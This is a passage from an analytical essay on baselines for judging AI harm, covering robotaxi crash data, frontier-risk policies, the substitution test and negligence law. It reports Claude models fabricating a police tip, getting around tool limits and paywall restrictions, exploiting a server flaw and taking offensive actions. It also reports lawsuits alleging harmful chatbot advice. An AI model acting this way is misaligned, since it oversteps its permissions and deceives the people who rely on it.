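These comparisons treat each robotaxi mile as a replacement for a human-driven mile. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty. Teoh and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. At the overall crash rates they report, the number of crashes would rise only if Waymo's cars drove more than about 3.2 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced (4.06 ÷ 1.28). That is a wide margin, but nobody has measured how many human-driven miles they replace.

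Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human rate, partly because 31 of its 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Under the no-AI baseline, having fewer people in cars who could be hurt is a real benefit, though it isn't evidence of better driving.

The data are too limited to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate it would have had only about 1.1 in that distance, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. Crash counts also leave out unsafe behavior that doesn't end in a collision, and incidents such as a Fourth of July traffic jam, as Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, pointed out in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

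### What the human average contains

The human rate includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people who drive aggressively. Teoh and colleagues say they compared Waymo with how people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive, and that both comparisons are legitimate.

A no-AI baseline should include drunk drivers to the extent that the AI replaces them. Someone who takes a robotaxi home from a bar might otherwise have driven, while someone who takes one to a morning meeting might otherwise have called a cab with a sober, experienced driver. The right comparison is therefore with the mix of drivers that robotaxis replace, which could be better or worse than the average.

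People who want a stricter test often object to using the human average, and the Streetsblog article calls the human bar "way too low". In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head complains instead that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. His argument is the better one for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but a low bar is a poor guide to how good they should become.

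The human average also includes older cars and worse driving conditions. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated vehicle with the latest safety equipment, driving on empty city streets in good weather. The human average comes from cars about 12 years old, on all sorts of roads, some of them in snow. The car, the road and the weather can matter as much as the driver. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

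Teoh and colleagues matched Waymo's cars and human drivers by urban area and year and excluded freeways, but they lacked the mileage figures to match them by car age, time of day or speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes. That suggests Waymo's cars were on slower streets, but without the mileage figures nobody can say how much of the difference in crashes the slower streets explain.

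### Why a better average may not be enough

Even if somebody built a like-for-like average, Koopman and Widen think it could mislead, because better safety equipment can mask worse driving. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles have 10% fewer deaths than the human fleet, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In that case, the same car is more dangerous when the computer drives it than when a person does.

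Suppose that, over some distance, people driving ordinary cars have 100 crashes, people driving new cars with automatic braking have 70, and computers driving those same new cars have 90. The AI prevented ten crashes if passengers would otherwise have gone back to their old cars, but it caused 20 if people would otherwise have driven the new cars themselves. A regulator who could require automatic braking and forbid the driving software should use the second comparison. Koopman and Widen cite a 2023 analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars still seemed much safer than the national fleet.

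An average can also improve while some people become less safe. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that road deaths fall by half but everyone who dies is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that. Koopman and Widen also cite a European Commission ethics report, which says automation should not increase the risk to any category of road user.

The natural remedy is a separate baseline for each group, but dividing the data this way soon leaves too few cases to compare reliably. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate. That figure comes from three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars may have cut the danger to cyclists by more than half or more than tripled it.

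Koopman and Widen's last objection is about fault. They write that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide." If a computer driver runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk, its maker might reply that the fleet has halved road deaths, but a human driver who did the same couldn't use that defense.

They are right about that, but they are objecting to a misuse of the baseline. Whether the car drove negligently is a separate question from whether the fleet makes the roads safer. The maker can owe damages for the pedestrian's death and still have good grounds for keeping its cars on the road, just as the triage service in the earlier example was right to keep its tool even though five particular callers died because of it. Koopman and Widen would largely agree, since they call a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient.

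The separation protects developers too, because one terrible crash doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous overall. Teoh and colleagues note that single notorious crashes helped end the driverless programs of Uber and Cruise, though such events may not represent a fleet's wider record.

Crashes that weren't the AI's fault may still belong in the overall count. A robotaxi that keeps braking for no visible reason could get hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes together. The IIHS figures count every crash, regardless of fault, and suggest that Waymo's cars get rear-ended about 40% less often than human drivers, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

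### The baseline in rules for severe risks

AI developers and lawmakers use a similar comparison when they ask whether a model could help someone commit mass murder. A model that repeats information found in any library adds little to what an attacker could already do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. One is that the risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the outcome with existing tools and resources ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without frontier AI, the most advanced kind.

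The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the policy covers only specific, measurable threats that pass all five tests. But the "net new" test is broader than it sounds. An outcome also counts as new if people could not previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, or if that type of attacker could not have achieved it at all. For example, a weapon that only governments could once build would pass this test if AI enabled a small group to build it.

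The threshold for biological and chemical weapons also uses 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available that year. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. The "Critical" level for hacking has no such baseline and only describes what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

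These thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for hacking. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal duties, repeats the 2021 comparison for biological and chemical threats.

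California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the governor approved the law on 29 September 2025.

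California's SB 53 also uses a version of the no-AI baseline. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law excludes the risk from information a model gives out if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from any source "other than a foundation model." A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model of the kind behind most chatbots, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

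SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the information is already public, while OpenAI's threshold depends on what a novice could achieve. A model might gather facts from 40 obscure papers, put them in order and work out why a novice's experiment keeps failing. Even if every fact is public, the novice could not have solved the problem alone, so the model could well cross OpenAI's threshold. The developer might still invoke SB 53's exclusion, and the dispute would be over the words "substantially similar form". An explanation of one person's mistakes is not much like 40 scattered papers, so the exclusion probably shouldn't apply.

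### When the alternative is another AI

When several companies offer similar AI systems, removing one of them changes little. If the health assistant shut down, many of its users would switch to another chatbot, so the baseline without it includes the use of other AI products.

A baseline that moves with each release can make a large change almost invisible. Suppose a group of novices has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous project with the tools of 2021. Five developers then release models one after another, and each release raises the chance by two percentage points, to 12% in the end. Every model adds two points to what was available the day before, but the chance after the fifth is ten points higher than with the 2021 tools. A rule that held back any model adding five points or more would let all five through if it used the moving baseline. With 2021 as a fixed baseline, the same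 rule would stop the third model, which brings the total increase to six points.

The moving baseline still correctly measures the effect of one developer's decision. If the fifth developer alone held back its model, the chance would fall only from 12% to 10%. But each developer can argue that holding back alone would change little, much as each vendor could blame the other when two credit checks wrongly flagged the same applicant.

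OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and considers a moving one in deciding how strictly to guard it. Its biological threshold stays fixed at 2021. But if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, raising the "baseline risk" for everyone, OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its own safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company.

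A baseline fixed at a past year becomes harder to reconstruct over time, because testers can't give a control group the internet of 2021, and before long some of the novices will never have studied without AI. Using a fixed year also means that changes unrelated to AI, such as cheaper laboratory equipment, get counted as effects of the model. SB 53 avoids this second problem by excluding foundation models from the baseline while letting other public sources stay up to date. But those sources increasingly contain text written by AI. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, a developer could argue that the information now has a source "other than a foundation model", and the exclusion doesn't clearly rule out that reading.

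The same drift can happen in everyday services. Suppose the second town closes its nurse line because so many people text the assistant, leaving residents with options like those in the first town. The next year, a reviewer who compares the assistant with what users would do without it will find that it prevents 75 injuries per 1,000. Compared with the year before it arrived, it still causes 40 more per 1,000.

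## Comparing with a person given the same information and controls

A reviewer who finds that an AI system leaves people worse off still doesn't know what to fix. The health assistant in the invented case told a man with a blood clot that he had probably strained a muscle. Its judgment may have been poor, or one text message may have been too little for anyone to go on. To tell which, the reviewer can use the matched-human baseline, which puts an ordinary person in the assistant's position. If most people would have sent the same reply, the problem was probably what the assistant had to work with, but if most would have done better, its judgment was at fault.

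Testing both the people and the AI under better conditions also helps. Suppose a reviewer collects messages from 100 users who turned out to have a clot, then counts how many of those users ordinary people would fail to send to hospital and how many the assistant would.

| | Message only | Message, photo of the leg and recent travel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 55 missed | 20 missed |
| Assistant | 60 missed | 50 missed |

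With only the message, the assistant does nearly as well as people do, so most people would have sent the man the same reply. With the photo and the travel history, it misses 50 clots while people miss 20. The task was so hard with the message alone that this large difference in judgment didn't show. Adding a photo button would prevent ten of the assistant's 60 misses, whereas an assistant that used the photo as well as people do would prevent 40. A company that looked only at the first column might expect the button to solve the problem.

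### What has to match

Each condition in the table below can change a finding if the reviewer gets it wrong.

| Condition | Unmatched comparison | What changes when it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The person sees the man's leg, but the assistant had one sentence | Overlooking the swelling no longer counts against the assistant, though failing to ask about it still may |
| Output channel | The person can telephone a patient, but the assistant can only text | Failing to wake a sleeping patient is no longer an error of judgment |
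| Time | A moderator studies a video for ten minutes, but the filter had one second | A mistake that looked careless may be one that most people would make |
| Workload | A clerk reads one file, but the system read 3,000 that day | The clerk's accuracy probably falls, so the system looks better |
| Permissions | A bank employee can block a payment, but the AI can only flag it | If the AI flagged the payment, the failure lies with whoever ignored the flag |
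| Instructions | A nurse puts safety first, but the operator told the AI to keep callers out of hospital | If the nurse would have obeyed the same instruction, the fault lies with its author |

People who test AI models face the same problem when they compare a model's score with a human one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends giving people the same instructions as the AI, including any worked examples, and the same response format and external tools. It specifies a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and then reports what percentage of them the AI outperforms. An incident reviewer could do the same, since "worse than 80 people in 100" is more informative than "worse than an ordinary person".

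Researchers can also make the conditions unfair to the AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies in which human participants get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model gets the task with no examples. It also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

Reviewers can't correct for such differences unless testers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers who use a human baseline should describe who the participants were, how they recruited and motivated them, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Those without one should explain why and offer another comparison. The detail about motivation matters because volunteers who guess to finish early will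 make almost any system look good.

Some researchers would also allow for the machine's own limitations. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarizes an argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone that a "species-fair" comparison must make this allowance, because a system may have an ability that the test prevents it from showing. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it is less relevant to an injury, because the man with the clot had to act on the reply he received, whatever the model could have produced in another format.

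### Whether to match the AI's advantages

An AI may also have abilities that no person has. Many robotaxis carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Their computers can also react faster than a driver.

Suppose a robotaxi is traveling at 30 mph at night when a child steps out 20 meters ahead. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would cover those 20 meters before braking and hit the child at full speed. The car's computer can normally start braking within 0.3 seconds, which would stop the car about three meters short of the child. This time, the software first classifies the child as a blowing plastic bag and takes 1.2 seconds to start braking, so the car hits the child at about 25 mph.

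The robotaxi did slightly better than an ordinary driver would have done, and much worse than a driver with the robotaxi's sensors and reaction time. Engineers who reconstruct crashes with simulated human drivers also have to choose between these two baselines. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) examines contests between people and game-playing programs and concludes that no completely fair comparison exists.

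In an inquiry into harm, the right comparator depends on what the reviewer wants to know. To find out whether the car did worse than a person would have, the reviewer should compare it with an unaided driver. If the question is whether the software made good use of the data it had, the reviewer should show people the lidar readings and let them decide without time pressure what the object was. A company that promotes its cars' superior sensors has little reason to object to this second comparison. If nearly everyone recognizes a child, the software misread good data.

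Speed is harder to match, because people can't react as fast as a computer. Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system solves problems. In the robotaxi case, a reviewer could report that the software misclassified the child and that this delayed its reaction by 0.9 seconds, without assuming that any human driver could have reacted in 0.3 seconds.

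### The substitution test

Accident investigators have used a similar comparison, called the substitution test, since the 1990s. Neil Johnston, a human-factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed it in 1995. The psychologist James Reason made it part of a wider method for deciding when to blame someone for an accident.

*Engineering a Safety Culture* (Reason, 1997) describes Johnston's test, in which the investigator imagines replacing the person who made the mistake with someone in the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience. The investigator then asks whether the replacement would probably have acted differently, given "how events unfolded and were perceived by those involved in real time". If not, Johnston thought that blame would only hide problems in the system and punish one of its victims.

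Reason preferred this to the view of the English judge Lord Denning, who ruled in 1978 that a single lapse could justify dismissal in some highly skilled jobs. Reason objected that everybody makes mistakes, so an employer who applied this rule consistently would eventually have to dismiss every pilot.

Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have made the same mistake. This test is much more lenient than Johnston's. Suppose that 30 out of 100 similar pilots would have misread a dial. A replacement would probably have read it correctly, so blame is still possible under Johnston's question. But few of the 100 could be sure of reading it correctly, so blame is inappropriate under Reason's. A reviewer should therefore estimate how many people would have made the mistake, and not just report that the person passed or failed.

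Health services use the test as part of a "just culture", in which staff can report errors without fear of unfair punishment but can still face sanctions for reckless conduct. Reviewers using a form from EPUT, an English National Health Service trust, consider whether peers with similar experience and qualifications would have behaved the same way, whether the person missed training that colleagues received, and whether senior staff failed to provide the usual supervision. If any answer is yes, the guidance on the form is that reviewers should not single out the individual and should look toward wider changes. Ireland's health service, the HSE, keeps such investigations separate from line management so that staff don't experience them as performance reviews.

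The test needs some adjustment for AI. Its main purpose is to protect workers from unfair blame, and a nurse who never received the relevant training has a good excuse. A developer can't use that excuse for its model, because the developer chose the training. The developer often designed the interface as well, so a finding that anyone would have made the same mistake may just point to another of the developer's decisions.

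It is also unclear who counts as an AI's peer. The health assistant may know more medical facts than most nurses, but it has never examined a leg. The matched-human baseline avoids this problem by using an ordinary person, but that sets a low standard for a product that its maker advertises as an expert.

### Hindsight

Johnston includes the phrase "in real time" because reviewers know the outcome. Someone who has just read about the clot will find the warning signs in the man's message obvious. Asking a group of people what they would have replied won't remove this bias if they know that the case went badly.

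A better method is to mix the man's message with 200 others, most of them from people with minor complaints, and have the participants answer them all at the assistant's pace. Perhaps 90 participants in 100 would send him to hospital if they knew that somebody had been hurt, but only 40 would do so under these conditions, and 40 is the fair baseline. The reviewer should also count how many healthy people the participants send to hospital, because a participant who sent everyone would catch every clot without telling the serious cases from the minor ones.

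Establishing what information was available can be easier for an AI than for a person. An investigator usually has to rely on a pilot's memory of what the instruments showed, but an AI operator that keeps complete logs can reproduce exactly what the system received.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

One objection to the substitution test is that it can excuse bad practices that are common. If every nurse on a ward skips a safety check, any replacement from that ward would skip it too.

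Reason's method partly deals with this. Before applying the substitution test, the investigator considers whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure and, if so, whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Someone who ignored a good procedure may have been reckless, even if many colleagues did the same, while a procedure that nobody could follow suggests a fault in the organization. Vietnam Airlines uses a version in which investigators also consider whether the violation had become part of "local working practices".

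That leaves bad practice that nobody recognizes as bad. If no one ever taught the nurses to ask about recent flights, each of them will pass the test honestly. It is fair not to blame any of them, but their patients are in just as much danger. A reviewer who finds that ordinary people would have made an AI's mistake should likewise look beyond the model rather than conclude that the service was good enough.

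### A school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a school bus that stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

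The robotaxi sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, and the agent answered "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, but there was no crash. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the report in March.

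To apply the substitution test to the agent, a reviewer would need to know what the agent saw, how long the video took to arrive and how many other cars needed help at the time. The preliminary report does not describe the agent's view of the street. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles about their remote agents' qualifications, connection delays and interventions. All seven refused to disclose how often the agents intervened, which makes it hard for outsiders to give the person in the comparison the same workload.

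The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent who recognized the bus but couldn't make out the lights might answer "No", and so might one who saw the lights but took the bus for something else. Waymo could show the same video and prompt to 100 trained agents during an ordinary shift. If 40 answered "No", Waymo should change the prompt or improve the picture, but if only two did, it should look at how this agent was working.

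The robotaxi needs a separate comparison. A human driver who had already stopped and then heard "No" over the phone from someone in another state could still see the flashing lights and would probably have stayed put. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice, which suggests that the car did not have to follow the agent's answer. If so, continuing was an error of judgment, but if Waymo had designed the software to accept whatever the agent said, the fault was in the permissions.

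Waymo might point out that five other vehicles passed the same bus. That is a good reason to examine the street, which has five lanes and no median, and how well drivers there notice a stopped bus. It is weaker evidence of how a typical driver would behave, because the NTSB counted only the vehicles that passed. Also, the robotaxi stopped, asked for advice and received a wrong answer, which none of the other drivers is known to have done. They may have been impatient or distracted.

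An act also doesn't become lawful because many people do it. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and remain stopped, for a school bus displaying its signals. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, cites a survey estimate of about 39.3 million illegal passings in a year. Each of those drivers still broke the law, though so many violations are a reason to improve enforcement.

This was one of many such lapses. Waymo had told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. By January, the school district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that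 they were perhaps ten times worse, and argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their license.

The comparison with one person's license is a little unfair, since a fleet meets far more school buses than any one driver does. Violations per stopped bus would be a better measure. But Koopman is right that repetition matters. He reports that only about 2% of drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. Waymo had received the same kind of warning many times, so a person given the same information would also have known about the earlier violations. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running, and the company refused. A reviewer who treats each violation as the first will miss that decision, which people had plenty of time to consider.

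### What a contractor would have done

For software agents, which browse websites and carry out tasks on their own, a natural comparison is with a contractor given the same access and instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides several cases for trying this comparison. In October, the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and systems, with what it called minimal real-world impact.

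Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

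Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying anything, signing in to a site or registering on one, giving out personal details and sending anything that could do damage, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A contractor given the same instructions might well have sent a few harmless forms, and a careless one might have typed "test" into the police form. Hardly anyone would have invented a memory of a murder suspect. People don't need a written rule against lying to the police, so the gap in the instructions explains why the model submitted forms but not why it made up evidence. The invented tip was a failure of judgment, even though it did almost no damage.

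The comparison is less clear for some other cases. Claude models used URL shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of the behavior it reported "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Many contractors with a deadline would try a workaround too, particularly if nobody had explained what the restriction was for. That makes the behavior easier to understand, but a client who had set the limit on purpose would still object, whether a person or a model got around it.

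In another group of cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Most contractors with an ordinary research task would have recognized that this was off limits. Fortune also describes a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. A contractor would have no excuse for submitting them if the instructions made that limit clear.

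Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures, according to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report (2026). But it adds that people give AI ambiguous tasks every day. The contractor in the comparison should therefore get the same vague instructions as the model, not the improved ones written afterwards. A sensible contractor would often ask for clarification. If the model had no way to ask, the reviewer should assume the contractor couldn't either, and consider whether the contractor would then have guessed or stopped.

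A reviewer can also replay the same situation for a model with one condition changed, which is impossible with a person. Anthropic did this after an earlier set of cybersecurity incidents, making it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, so better information alone would not have fixed that behavior.

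## Comparing with a trained professional

If a triage nurse had told the man with the clot to wait a week, a court would compare her with other nurses, because patients call a nurse for knowledge that most people don't have. She could not defend herself by showing that most people would have told him the same. The professional baseline likewise compares an AI with a trained professional. Before using it, a court has to decide whether a system with no qualifications must meet a professional's standard at all, and if so, which profession's.

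### Accepted practice and its limits

English law bases the standard of care largely on what the profession accepts. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether the benefits of relaxants outweighed their risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent merely because others would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

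An action is therefore not necessarily negligent just because most of the profession disagrees with it. Suppose a reviewer shows the man's message to 100 triage nurses, and 85 send him to hospital while 15 tell him to wait. If the 15 were following a considered protocol, such as sending people in only when they report swelling or breathlessness, they might count as a responsible body. If they forgot to ask about swelling, they made the same mistake as the assistant and would not count as one. The reviewer therefore needs to know the nurses' reasons as well as how many chose each option.

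Judges can also reject what a profession accepts. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. American courts have usually deferred more to doctors. But since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, whatever their profession's custom. An AI assistant that gave accurate advice but left out the danger of following it would fail the same standard.

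*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) shows how a court constructs the professional baseline. A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor on call did not come. His heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. A breathing tube would have prevented this. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but she said she would not have inserted a tube even if she had come.

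The House of Lords first considered what this doctor would have done, and then whether not inserting the tube would have been negligent. Experts disagreed about the tube, and the judges found the view that supported her defensible, so the claim failed. The judges added that a court may disregard expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. Under this test, the court starts from what the real doctor would have done, rather than what the best doctor in the hospital would have done, and corrects it only where it would have fallen below the required standard.

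### Who must meet the standard

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Mrs. Weston was on her third lesson when she failed to straighten the wheel after a left turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of Mr. Nettleship, a friend who had agreed to teach her. Hardly anyone could meet that standard on a third lesson, but Lord Denning wrote that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough." The court halved Nettleship's damages because he had shared control of the car.

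Another judge, Lord Justice Megaw, said that a standard based on each driver's experience would be unworkable, because the court would have to assess the driver's skill in every trial. Denning openly said that insurance also mattered. He did not think Weston was morally to blame, but she had a policy that would pay.

A language model can't do better than its training allows, and neither could Weston, the learner driver in *Nettleship*. The case suggests that this limitation is no excuse, and the reasons for ignoring it are stronger for a developer than for a learner. People can only learn to drive by driving, usually on public roads, whereas a developer can keep testing a model before releasing it.

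English law does excuse some limitations. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998), a truck driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had starved his brain of glucose. The Court of Appeal held that he was not negligent. A developer whose careful testing missed a hidden fault could make a similar argument about its own conduct, though less easily if the model had already failed in the same way.

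The standard for a professional depends on the post they hold, not their experience. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), an inexperienced doctor in a baby unit put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. The Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard for a beginner, but it cleared him because he had asked a senior doctor to check his work. An AI system that passes a difficult case to a qualified person may meet the standard in the same way.

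Courts usually hold people who do only part of a professional's work to a lower standard than the professional. When a jeweler pierced a woman's ears and she developed an abscess, an English court in 1938 expected the care of a competent jeweler, not a surgeon. In *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), a man died after taking a remedy from a practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine. The judge did not compare the practitioner with a doctor, but held that somebody who practices alongside orthodox medicine should check whether its journals have reported dangers in a remedy. The practitioner had met that standard, so the widow lost her claim.

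The closest precedent for a chatbot that listens to people's troubles may be *Nally v Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man died by suicide after pastors at his church had counseled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to make such referrals. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help.

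A chatbot company could rely on *Nally*, since its product is not a therapist either. But the pastors offered personal and religious support within their church, which the court was reluctant to burden. A company that charges for subscriptions and designs its product to keep people talking has a weaker claim to the same protection, and the claim is weaker still if the product diagnoses or prescribes.

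### The careful and competent driver

Road traffic law already demands more care than most drivers take. In *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, the legal scholar James Goudkamp links this to compulsory insurance. Judges who knew that an insurer would pay demanded so much care that liability became almost automatic. Goudkamp quotes a 1984 New South Wales Law Reform Commission report, which observed that relatively few defendants would be liable if courts strictly applied the standards of ordinary road users.

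The driver in this comparison is therefore much better than the average driver in the robotaxi figures. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both this comparison and a no-AI baseline. It requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorized automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase "careful and competent" comes from criminal law, where careless driving means driving below that standard. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

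Automated vehicles could make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This would happen if drivers in general had four crashes per million miles, automated vehicles had three, and careful and competent drivers had two. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, also refers to a "competent and careful human driver", and engineers have built computer models of how quickly that driver would react.

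Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for damage that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, regardless of fault. As Goudkamp explains, the insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The victim only has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, not that a careful driver would have avoided it. The comparison with a careful driver helps determine which vehicles may use the roads.

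American victims of automated vehicle crashes often have to prove that a product was defective, which can mean paying experts to examine its software. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2023) propose a simpler test, in which a court would compare what the computer did in each crash with what an attentive, unimpaired, reasonable human driver would have done. If a person driving the same way would have been negligent, the computer driver would be considered negligent too, and the manufacturer would be liable. Jurors can make this comparison from a video of the crash, without reading any code.

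The test works well for a 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An attentive driver in the robotaxi's place might still have hit her, but would not have driven on with her under the car.

Koopman and Widen's standard works less well when a machine fails to use an advantage that people lack. The robotaxi that misclassified a child as a plastic bag still braked slightly sooner than an attentive driver would have, so it passes the test despite its software's error. The standard is better as a minimum than as a full account of what a manufacturer owes.

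### Suits over self-harm, medical advice and violence

Nobody licenses chatbots the way states license drivers and doctors, so using the professional baseline for chatbots is more contentious. Many cases now in American courts raise the issue. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Nearly everything in these suits about what a chatbot did is still an allegation.

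One of the suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that when Mathias asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. A therapist who heard that question from him would ask about his plans and make sure an adult knew. Other claimants make the comparison explicit. One suit, described by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), accuses OpenAI of offering a product that in effect practices psychotherapy without a license.

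Comparing a chatbot with a therapist means comparing what each can do as well as what each says. A therapist can phone a parent or arrange an emergency assessment, but a chatbot can do neither unless the company has given it a way to contact someone. If the claimant complains that nobody intervened, the conduct to judge is the company's decision about what the product could do. If the complaint is that the chatbot encouraged the user, its inability to contact anyone is irrelevant.

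#### The epilepsy suit

The clearest use of the professional baseline is in a lawsuit that Bowen Wan's parents filed on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes their allegations. Wan, who was 31, took 400 milligrams of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine a day. She worried that it was affecting her speech, and she had job interviews coming because Amazon was eliminating her role. According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model then behind her version of ChatGPT, gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January.

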